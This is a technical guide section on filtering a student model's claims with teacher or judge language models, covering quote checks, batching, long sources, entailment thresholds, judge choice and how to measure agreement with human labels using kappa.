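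A program can check whether the judge's quotes appear in the source. *VERDI* (2026) searches for every passage the judge has put in quotation marks and uses the share it finds as one sign of how far to trust the verdict. It counts a passage as found if 80% of the words match, but a developer working from clean digital text can reasonably require an exact match.

*Verifiable by Construction* lets the judge use only the quote as evidence, which suits its purpose of testing whether a citation stands on its own. For training data, the judge should also read the surrounding text, since a quote cut from its sentence can mislead.

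Evidence that judges check text against sources more accurately when they reason before giving a verdict is limited, though the practice is popular. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested three published prompts on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries a judge passes and the share of bad ones it catches, so guessing scores 50%. With GPT-4o, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning averaged 77.4%, against 76.6% and 73.0% for the others. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 73.2%, while one of the other prompts reached 74.4%. The prompts differed in more than the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. It does show that wording matters, since Qwen 2.5 72B ranged from 67.4% to 75.3% depending on the prompt.

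### One claim or many per call

Sending one claim per call is simple, but the judge has to read the source again each time. With a 3,000-word source and ten claims, that is 30,000 words of reading instead of 3,000.

A judge given many claims in one call may skip some. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that checks the comments in a peer review against the paper under review. Its batched version numbered the comments and asked once more for any that the first answer missed, after which none were missing. *VeriFastScore* (2025) has a single model both extract and judge the claims in one pass, and a manual review of 21 outputs found missed claims in 29% of them. Splitting and numbering the claims beforehand is safer, because a program can then count the verdicts and request any that are missing.

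Batching could also change the verdicts, for instance if a run of supported claims made the judge more likely to miss an unsupported one. A developer can check by having the judge evaluate a few hundred claims both singly and in batches. If the two sets of verdicts differ much, the error rates measured on single claims won't apply to the batches.

### Long sources

When a source is too long for the judge, or too expensive to send with every claim, the developer can split it and send only the relevant parts. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences and picks the five chunks that best match the claim. If the search misses the right chunk, the judge will reject a supported claim, and the developer won't be able to tell from the judge's output that the search caused the error.

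The support for a claim can also be spread over several chunks. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* gives an example in which the system checks a four-sentence text in overlapping pairs of sentences. One claim depends on the first, second and fourth sentences together, so no pair supports it, and the system finds the support only when it then checks the whole text.

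A compromise is to compare each claim with the source at several scales. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides a document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts and compares the claim with each part. The large parts help it find support spread across several passages, and the small ones make a single contradicting sentence easier to detect. This takes at most 31 comparisons per claim, however long the document is, which is practical only with a small model.

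Few tests cover this problem. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) built its own benchmark from documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens (word pieces) because existing ones didn't require reading long texts. A model inserted the errors, which may make them easier to find than the errors a student model makes itself.

### Showing the judge human-labelled errors

Most judges work from instructions alone. Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge also shows the judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors that human annotators marked in them. The judge can then see which details of the article models tend to get wrong, and what the annotators counted as an error.

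The team tested it on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. For each summary, the judge received the other nine summaries of the same article with their annotations.

| Judge | Best balanced accuracy without examples | With FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
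| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

The three bigger judges improved greatly, while the smallest didn't improve, apparently because it couldn't use the examples. On three other sets, where the unaided judge was already better, o3-mini gained between 4 and 10 points. Adding more examples mainly helped the judge catch more errors, but also caused slightly more false alarms.

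Even so, the best judge passed 74 of the 396 summaries with clear errors (19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). It did worse on summaries that the annotators called "benign", which added true information that was not in the article. A strict support test should reject those, but the judge passed 50 of the 84. When the team offered "benign" as a third verdict, the judge used it for only 10 of the 84.

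FaithJudge needs human labels for every source it judges. That makes sense when the student writes many texts from the same sources, as in reinforcement learning. For a dataset with one text per source, people would have to do the labeling that the judge was supposed to save them.

### Small entailment models

An entailment model is a small network trained only to decide whether one text follows from another. It usually returns a score between 0 and 1 without an explanation. *MiniCheck* popularized this approach for checking language models in 2024. Its developers had too few human labels, so they used GPT-4 to write training examples, including claims that a model could verify only by combining several sentences.

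On simple claims, MiniCheck did nearly as well as GPT-4o and better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it is much smaller than both. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested the models on about 3,000 of the biography claims that Min and colleagues had collected. MiniCheck had an F1 score of 0.827, against 0.840 for GPT-4o and 0.731 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Small models fall further behind large ones on harder material. Tamber and colleagues found that Bespoke-MiniCheck, a later 7-billion-parameter version, averaged 73.5% across their four datasets, close to GPT-4o's 77.4%, but scored only 55.7% on FaithBench. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a newer detector, cites a finding that a small fine-tuned model fell far behind larger ones on claims that require complex reasoning.

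Training small entailment models on claims about a project's own documents closes much of their gap with large language models. Leemann, Petridis and colleagues (2025) found in *Auto-GDA* that the small models trailed the large ones by about 20% on answers written from retrieved documents. They had a language model write supported and unsupported claims about the project's documents. A teacher scored the claims, the system paraphrased them for variety, and an algorithm selected the most useful ones for training. The adapted models matched the large ones with about a tenth of the computation, and the method needed as few as 30 human-labelled examples to tune its settings.

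Such gains are smaller outside the training data. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on financial documents. Its F1 score rose from 67.3 to 86.4 on the project's own test data, but only from 59.7 to 70.5 and from 53.1 to 60.7 on two outside sets. Recent small verifiers also give reasons. The *InFi-Check* verifier returns its evidence and the type of error, and *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model to write short reasoning before a one-word answer.

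### The acceptance threshold

An entailment model returns a score, so the developer has to choose the score needed to pass. In *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a program draws up a set of facts, such as a patient's symptoms, and a language model turns them into a clinical note. An entailment model checks that the note expresses each fact. If it doesn't, the language model rewrites the note, up to ten times. The team varied the passing threshold and compared the entailment model's verdicts with 500 human verdicts.

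| Threshold | Purity of accepted items | Good items rejected | Accuracy of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 87.1% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| 0.80 | 92.6% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| 0.85 | 96.1% | 3.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.90 | 98.5% | 9.9% | 98.4% |
| 0.95 | 99.8% | 21.8% | 94.3% |

Raising the threshold always made the accepted items purer, but above 0.85 it made the final dataset worse. Cheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the verifier sending back good notes and the language model introducing errors while trying to fix them.

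A developer who discards rejected claims avoids that problem and only loses data. In the batch of 10,000 claims, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 would discard about 1,450 more of the 8,000 supported claims. If a larger judge reviews whatever the small model doesn't accept, a strict threshold only adds calls to the larger judge. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* uses 0.99 for that reason. These thresholds don't carry over to other models or kinds of text, because a score of 0.85 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.85 from another.

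### How strong the teacher must be

Developers often pick the largest model they can afford. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is necessary. They produced a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, in which every claim cited a web page. They then altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or swapping in an irrelevant source. This gave 624 pairs of claim and citation. For each pair, eight judges decided whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the facts.

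The table lists the judges by price, relative to the cheapest.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 |
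| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 |

Price was a poor predictor of how well a model judged. GPT-5-mini was the best judge of relevance, at about a twenty-third of the price of Opus. Opus scored highest on factual support, but the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlapped. Only about 115 of the pairs (18.4%) were supported, which is too few to separate judges with such close scores.

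The relevance scores are harder to interpret because the prompt wrongly combined two questions. It asked whether the page discussed the same topic and also whether it provided supporting information, which was meant to be a separate question. Judges disagreed most often about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim. All eight judges marked fewer pages as relevant than were relevant according to the reference labels. Some of the differences between the judges may come from how each one interpreted the instructions.

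When checking factual support, the judges erred mainly by being too strict. They rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of alteration, but GPT-5.4-mini also wrongly rejected 18.3% of the supported pairs and GPT-OSS-120B 47.0%. Their F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported pairs and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%.

Those two judges have almost the same F1 score but would produce very different training sets. Out of the 10,000 claims, GPT-5.4-mini would keep about 6,540 supported and 280 unsupported ones, so 95.9% of the claims it kept would be supported. GPT-OSS-120B would keep about 4,240 supported and 47 unsupported ones, or 98.9% supported. A developer with plenty of data might prefer GPT-OSS-120B, which is stricter and cheaper, while one with little data might prefer GPT-5.4-mini.

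The reference labels are a problem because two of the eight judges helped produce them. Six language models voted on each pair, and a person then reviewed the votes and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. The six included GPT-5-mini, which came top as a judge on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came top on support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't drive their results, and point to the disputed cases, which the person decided. On those cases GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but on support Opus scored 0.672, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780. The finding that cheap judges can compete therefore looks sounder than the ranking of the top judges, though all the results rest on one document.

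Among the Qwen models that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the 27-billion-parameter judge also did worse than the 9-billion one, getting 156 of the 300 claims right against 186. The larger model's definite verdicts were slightly more accurate, 81% against 75%, but it gave far fewer of them. The team had switched off the models' reasoning, which may have hurt the larger one more. For claims that a careful reader could settle by reading the source, a developer should try a few cheap models on the project's own labelled sample before paying for a large one.

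### When the student catches up with the teacher

To check a calculation or a conclusion drawn from several facts, the judge has to do some of the work itself. *Variation in Verification* (Yefan Zhou, Austin Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 models that both solved problems and judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

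Overall, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging them. On easy problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability, then sharply among models that solved about 90% or more of them. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear. On hard problems, it nearly vanished, as balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, even for the most capable judges, and didn't improve with ability in the other subjects.

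The judges' written reasoning helps explain why they rejected good solutions to hard problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own answer was wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrong rejections contained this kind of mistake. *Variation in Verification* also cites Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a judge's performance depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself.

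Judges recognised right answers about equally well whichever model wrote them, but they missed far more of the strong models' mistakes. The fall from 68% to 17% that Gupta and Joshi quote comes from this study, in which Qwen 2.5 72B judged mathematics by Llama 3.1 8B and then by Qwen3 32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the fall isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. Weak models contradicted themselves or made visible slips, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

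This matters to a developer whose student is improving. Suppose that 80% of the student's claims are supported, and that the teacher rejects 5% of the supported claims and accepts 32% of the unsupported ones. Out of 10,000 claims, the teacher accepts 640 unsupported ones, and 92.2% of the accepted claims are supported. The student then improves until 90% of its claims are supported, but its remaining errors are subtler and the teacher accepts 83% of them. The teacher now accepts 830 unsupported claims, and 91.2% of the accepted claims are supported. The accepted data is slightly worse even though the student has halved its errors, and filtering raises the supported share only about one percentage point above the student's own 90%.

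In practice, the decline should be smaller when the judge can consult a source, because a wrong date is as easy to look up in a strong student's text as in a weak one's. The mathematics results apply most directly to claims that need calculation or inference. Using a bigger teacher doesn't always solve the problem. *Variation in Verification* found little difference between GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B as judges of strong models' solutions, because neither helped much. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the same percentages may not hold for current ones.

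Developers can give the teacher something the student didn't have, such as an answer key, a calculator or the labelled errors that FaithJudge uses. They also need to remeasure the false accept rate whenever the student changes substantially, because a rate measured on an early version will make the filter look better than it is.

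## Measuring agreement with human labels

Developers usually measure how often a teacher errs on claims about prose by comparing its verdicts with a reference set, a sample of claims that people have labelled after reading the source. People also misread sources and disagree about borderline claims, so developers need to know how reliable the labels are before using them to judge the teacher.

### Building the reference set

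Human labelers should see the same source as the student. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. They had judge models check each claim against the video's transcript, title and description. For about 1,000 claims, half of them previously marked unsupported, they also gave one judge the video itself, and the number of supported claims rose by about 125. A labeler who reads the transcript would probably disagree on many of those claims with one who watches the video.

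Labellers should work without seeing the teacher's verdict, and preferably should not have built the system. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) describes such a check, in which two annotators from outside the team labelled 293 short answers about videos and agreed with the model grader on 97.6% of them. The grader had a reference answer to compare with, which makes the task much easier than checking a claim against a long source.

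Labelling each claim once covers the most claims on a fixed budget, but it doesn't show how often a second person would have disagreed. A common compromise is to have two people label a small shared set before they work separately. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's annotators agreed on 43 of 49 shared claims (87.8%), which the researchers considered good enough to continue with one label per claim. With a third labeller, most disagreements can be settled by majority vote.

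Some teams instead drop the claims that people disagree about. This makes the teacher look better, because disputed claims are usually the hardest. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that chose the better of two medical answers, using only the 576 pairs on which every clinician had agreed. The judge's kappa of 0.58 therefore doesn't measure how it performs on pairs the clinicians disagreed on. A developer can keep disputed claims in the set, mark them, and report the teacher's results with and without them.

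Cleaning the labels can also change which verifier looks best. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) compares ten fact verifiers before and after the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous examples. Four verifiers with similar scores changed places in the ranking.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is the share of claims on which the teacher and the human labels agree. In the batch of 10,000 claims, the teacher accepts 7,600 of the 8,000 supported claims and rejects 1,200 of the 2,000 unsupported ones. It agrees with the labels on 8,800 claims, or 88%. However, a program that accepted every claim would agree with the labels on 80%.

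Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if each kept the same overall share of acceptances but distributed them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

People mark 80% of the claims as supported, and the teacher accepts 84%. By chance, both would accept 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of the claims and both would reject 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2%, so chance agreement is 70.4%. Observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

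The table compares this teacher with three other verifiers on the same batch.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Agreement | Kappa | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 95% | 40% | 88.0% | 0.59 | 90.5% |
| Lenient teacher | 96% | 75% | 81.8% | 0.27 | 83.7% |
| Strict teacher | 80% | 5% | 83.0% | 0.59 | 98.5% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 0 | 80.0% |

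The lenient teacher agrees with the human labels on 81.8% of claims, but it accepts 1,500 of the 2,000 unsupported ones. Its low kappa of 0.27 reflects this problem. Kappa doesn't separate the first teacher from the strict one, however, because it counts false accepts and false rejects alike. The first teacher keeps 1,200 more supported claims than the strict one, but it also accepts 800 unsupported claims instead of 100. A developer choosing between them needs the false accept rate and the false reject rate.

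Kappa also depends on the base rate. Here is the first teacher again, with the same two error rates and different students:

| Base rate | Agreement | Agreement from accepting everything | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.3% | 95% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 88.0% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 77.5% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 67.0% | 20% | 0.35 |

The teacher's agreement with people is highest in the table for the best student, but a program that accepts everything would agree with them more often. The teacher is still useful because it removes 300 of the 500 unsupported claims.

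*ContextAdapt* (2026) shows the same effect when GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite judged whether outcomes were correct. The two models agreed on 90.8% of verdicts in one dataset and 83.7% in another, but kappa was slightly lower in the first, at 0.45 against 0.49. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 83% and 68%.

Many papers describe a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", following a convention that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. These ranges are the same regardless of the base rate or what the developer will do with the verdicts. The first teacher and the strict one both fall in the "moderate" range.

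### Labels from scratch and labels edited from the model's

People can correct a teacher model's labels more quickly than they can label from scratch. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises, tried both methods in 2024. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers with citations that 45 systems wrote to 36 questions. For each sentence in an answer, a trained assessor read the first passage that the sentence cited and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o chose from the same labels without giving reasons. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 of the questions and could see GPT-4o's label on the other 14.

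| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label in view |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label as GPT-4o | 56.0% | 72.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o chose partial support, assessor chose none | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o chose full support, assessor chose none | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The two conditions used different questions, so the 16-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the label. GPT-4o may have found the 14 questions easier. No assessor labelled the same sentences both ways, which would have separated the two explanations.

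Even if seeing the label caused the whole rise, the reason could be either that assessors adopted labels they would otherwise have rejected or that the labels alerted them to evidence they would otherwise have missed. In the last two rows, disagreements between partial and no support fell by almost half, while flat contradictions stayed about as common. The assessors apparently deferred to GPT-4o on borderline sentences but still overruled it when they thought it plainly wrong.

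Edited labels are a poor test of the model that helped to produce them, though they may be good enough to train on. If a filter accepted only sentences that GPT-4o labelled as fully supported, its false accept rate would be 27% and its false reject rate 25%, measured against the labels made from scratch. Against the edited labels, the rates would be 21% and 14%. The citation-judge benchmark described under "Setting up the teacher model as judge" has a related weakness, because two of the judges it tested had voted on its reference labels.

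Thakur and colleagues also scored each of the 45 systems by how well its citations supported its answers. Ranking the systems by GPT-4o's labels gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the labels assessors made from scratch, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88 to 0.89 (1 means the same order). Yet GPT-4o and the assessors gave different labels to 44% of the sentences. Mistakes on single sentences can largely cancel out in a system's average, as long as they affect all the systems similarly. A filter has to judge each claim separately, so a high correlation between averages is no evidence that the filter works.

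### When the human labels are wrong

To find out which label was right, the TREC team had another person and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, relabel 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed. Among the sentences labelled from scratch, this person chose GPT-4o's label for 51%, the original assessor's for 31%, and the third possible label for 18%.

The original assessors sometimes read carelessly, overlooking evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage and marking a supported sentence as unsupported. Occasionally they marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same, overlooked the end of a sentence, or chose partial support because the passage had a similar theme.

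The result doesn't prove that GPT-4o is more accurate than an assessor, because it rests on one person's labels for only the disputed sentences. That person also seems to have applied a looser standard than the original assessors, labelling half of these sentences as fully supported when the original assessors had labelled 47% of them as having no support.

It does show how unreliable a single label can be on this task. If the second person disagreed with the assessor on 69% of the disputed sentences, and those were 44% of all sentences labelled from scratch, two people would differ on roughly 30% of the total. The true figure could be higher, because nobody rechecked the sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed. The fact-checkers who labelled biographies for Min and colleagues agreed far more often, but they judged single facts instead of whole sentences.

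A small share of wrong human labels can greatly distort the measured false accept rate. Suppose that people mislabel 5% of the claims in the running example, independently of the teacher's mistakes. They mark 400 of the 8,000 supported claims as unsupported and 100 of the 2,000 unsupported claims as supported. Of the 2,300 claims now labeled unsupported, 400 are really supported. The teacher accepts 380 of those 400 and 760 of the other 1,900, so its false accept rate appears to be 50% instead of 40%. Even a perfect teacher would appear to have a false accept rate of 17%, because it would accept all 400 of the mislabeled supported claims.

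A second person who rechecks the disagreements can remove many of these errors, but not the ones that the teacher and the first labeller share. Correcting only disagreements can raise the teacher's score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The second person should therefore also recheck a sample of the agreements, without being told which claims the teacher and the first labeller agreed on.

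### Reference sets with too few errors

Even an accurately labelled reference set can be a weak test if it contains few unsupported claims. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, had to determine which of 40,840 citations written by language models were real. An automatic lookup searched scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search judged the citations the lookup had not confirmed. Before the study, Naboulsi required this pipeline to match at least 90% of blind hand labels.

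On a first sample of 50 citations, the pipeline agreed with the human labels 96% of the time, and the lookup alone agreed 46% of the time. Answering "real" every time would have scored 88%, because 44 of the citations were real. The pipeline beat that baseline by only four citations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.125). It labeled all 44 real citations correctly but missed two of the six fabricated ones. With so few fabricated citations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

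Naboulsi then drew a harder sample of 150 citations, with more fabricated ones, and labelled them without seeing the pipeline's evidence. With the sample weighted to represent the full collection, the pipeline scored 71.9%, against 54.6% for always answering "real". Only the pipeline was right on 57 citations, and only the constant answer was right on 21, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The pipeline caught 78% of the 73 fabricated citations.

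The two samples came from different sets of citations, and the second was chosen to include harder cases and labelled under a stricter procedure, so the fall from 96% to 71.9% doesn't mean that the judge got worse. Only the second sample showed that the pipeline was much better than always giving the same answer.

The larger sample also revealed where the mistakes came from:

| How the pipeline reached its verdict | Correct |
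|---|---|
| The judge overruled the lookup and called the citation real | 43 of 45 |
| The judge called the citation fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| The lookup called the citation real, so the judge never saw it | 12 of 20 |

The lookup's approvals were the least reliable, although the pipeline had accepted them without review. A single accuracy figure for the whole pipeline would have hidden this fault. Naboulsi responded by having the judge examine 6,852 of these approvals. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled the citations, so we can't tell from the study how often a second person would have agreed with the labels.

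The judge's behavior also changed during the run. In the first 16,500 of its 31,980 verdicts, it labeled 37% of citations as fabricated. In the next 7,500, that share rose to 49%, though the mix of citations had hardly changed, and it stayed near 50% afterwards. A reference set drawn only from the start of a run would miss a shift like this, so developers should sample from the whole run.

A purely random sample has to be large to contain enough unsupported claims. In the running example, 300 random claims would include only about 60 unsupported ones. If the teacher accepted 24 of those, its false accept rate could plausibly be from 29% to 53%, giving a purity of about 93% to 88%.

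The developer can't pick out unsupported claims in advance, but can label extra claims that the teacher rejected. If people label 200 of the 8,400 accepted claims and 200 of the 1,600 rejected ones, they would typically find 19 unsupported claims in the first group and 150 in the second. Dividing 19 by the total of 169 gives a false accept rate of 11%, far below the true 40%, because rejected claims are overrepresented in the sample. To correct this, the developer counts each accepted claim in the sample as 42 claims and each rejected one as 8. This gives an estimated 798 unsupported claims accepted and 1,200 rejected, for a false accept rate of 40%.

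Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's results need the same care. They balanced their samples so that Gemini 3 Flash, one of the three judges, had accepted about half the claims. In one annotator's sample of 101, Gemini flagged all 46 unsupported claims. But that sample included only 50 claims that Gemini had accepted, whereas Gemini accepted about 95% of the 11,943 claims in the full audit. Finding no mistakes among 50 accepted claims can't rule out that 6% of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. At that rate, Gemini would have wrongly accepted about 680 claims in the full audit, more than the 560 or so that it flagged. Its false accept rate, the share of unsupported claims that it accepted, could therefore be above 50%.

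### A useful judge with low agreement

A filter can be useful even when its agreement with human labels is low. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had one clinician audit 60 items from an early version of their medical training data, and the clinician rejected 10. Two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, then examined the same items.

The judges were poor at identifying what was wrong with an item. Each found three of the six items in which the clinician had marked a factual error, and one of the four with a hallucination. They did better at the simpler decision of whether to keep an item. The table shows the results of dropping every item that a judge scored as poor on at least one clinical criterion.

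| Judge | Rejected items caught | Good items kept | Agreement with the clinician | Share of kept items that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 70% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 10 | 39 of 50 | 78% | 95% |
| Accept everything | 0 of 10 | 50 of 50 | 83% | 83% |

Both judges agreed with the clinician less often than a program that accepted everything would have, but either would have removed most of the bad items. Gemini would also have removed 17 good items, and Gemma 11. A developer who can generate more data cheaply might accept that loss. The rates are very uncertain because they rely on one clinician, who rejected only 10 items. The clinician was also judging medical quality as well as factual accuracy.

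### Comparing the teacher with a second person

A teacher model can't be expected to agree with people more closely than people agree with one another, at least if their disagreements reflect real ambiguity. It therefore helps to measure both kinds of agreement on the same task. The table gives kappas from four studies, averaged over pairs of labellers where there were several.

| Study | What the labels record | People with each other | Model with people |
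|---|---|---|---|
| Dassen and colleagues | Whether a cited document supports a statement | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response shows an undesirable behaviour | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Whether a response declines to answer | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Li and colleagues | Which of two mathematical solutions is better | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Which of two medical answers is safer | 0.31 | 0.31 |

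*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tested the task closest to checking claims. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether documents supported the statements that cited them, and two people labelled 100 of its judgments. The model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similarly small gap on a different kind of question.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. They trained smaller models on a large Qwen model's comparisons of pairs of mathematical solutions. For each pair, this teacher model chose the better solution, or called them equally good or equally bad. Three people with engineering degrees labelled 100 pairs in the same way, without seeing the teacher's choices. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs, and at least two agreed on 95. The teacher matched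 the majority on 62 of those 95 (65%). Its kappas against the three individuals were 0.55, 0.53 and 0.47.

Many of the teacher's disagreements with people followed a pattern. When both solutions were right, the teacher tended to choose the tidier one, whereas people more often called them equal. When both were wrong, it tended to choose the less wrong one. It picked a winner in 60 of the 100 pairs, while the human labellers picked one in 47 to 59. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher is not equivalent to a human labeller but is good enough for training when combined with repeated voting. They ran it on each pair eight times and kept a comparison only if at least five answers agreed.

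The same team tested an automatic detector of responses that decline to answer. Its average kappa was 0.64, compared with the teacher's 0.51. People found the detector's task much easier than the teacher's and reached 0.90, so the detector fell 0.26 short of human agreement, while the teacher fell 0.20 short.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) ranks judge models by this comparison with people. Its 1,994 items have three human labels each, and the average kappa between people was 0.80. Of 54 judge models, 36 gave scores that correlated strongly with human scores, but only 27 also met the paper's standard for human-like agreement.

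A judge can agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable, if people agree little. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' judge agreed with clinicians about safety as well as clinicians agreed with each other, but both kappas were only 0.31. With agreement this low, a single label from either the judge or a clinician would be too noisy to trust.

People can also draw the line in different places. In the audit of video claims, all three judges agreed less often with one annotator than with the other:

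| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that annotator 1 considered supported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think the annotator tolerated mild exaggerations that GPT-5.2 flagged as overstatements. In the full audit, GPT-5.2 flagged between 12% and 19% of the claims, depending on the subject, while the other two flagged between 4% and 7%. Overstatement was the reason for more than 60% of GPT-5.2's flags.

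The annotators labelled mostly different claims, so annotator 1's sample may have been harder. Their six disagreements on the 49 shared claims suggest that the line was unclear to people too. Whether GPT-5.2 is too strict or the other judges are too lenient depends on how much exaggeration the developer will accept. The developer should define that limit in the labelling guidelines, with examples, before anyone measures agreement.

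### Why the figures cannot be ranked across tasks

A judge with a kappa of 0.95 in one paper is not necessarily better than a judge with 0.68 in another. The first figure comes from short answers graded against a reference answer, and the second from statements checked against whole documents. A judge choosing among four labels also has more ways to disagree than one choosing between two. Kappa also depends on the base rate, how the researchers selected the sample and how they handled disputed items.

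The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports kappas of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.90 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on three benchmarks for judge models. Which benchmark has the higher score can also depend on the measure. The model's raw agreement was 96.4% on the second benchmark and 95.6% on the third, although its kappa was lower on the second.

Agreement can also vary within a single project. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests a three-model panel that assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The panel's overall kappa with a human consensus was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. If a teacher model checks dates, causes and quotations, a single average could hide a similar spread.

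Published figures can help a developer decide which models to try. To choose between those models, the developer has to run each one on the same reference set, drawn from the project's own claims.

### Agreement between two models

Some teams compare their judge with another model instead of with people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline in which GLM-5.2 filtered records of AI agents at work to produce training data. To test the filter, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 of the same records, and the two models agreed on 91%. The researchers take this as support for using the filter.

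The models' agreement on 91 of 100 records shows that replacing one with the other would change few decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions are right. One model must be wrong on each of the nine records where they disagreed, so their error rates must average at least 4.5%. The average could be much higher, because both models could be wrong about any of the other 91. Likewise, if two teachers in the running example accepted the same 800 unsupported claims and made all the same other mistakes, they would agree on 100% of the batch.

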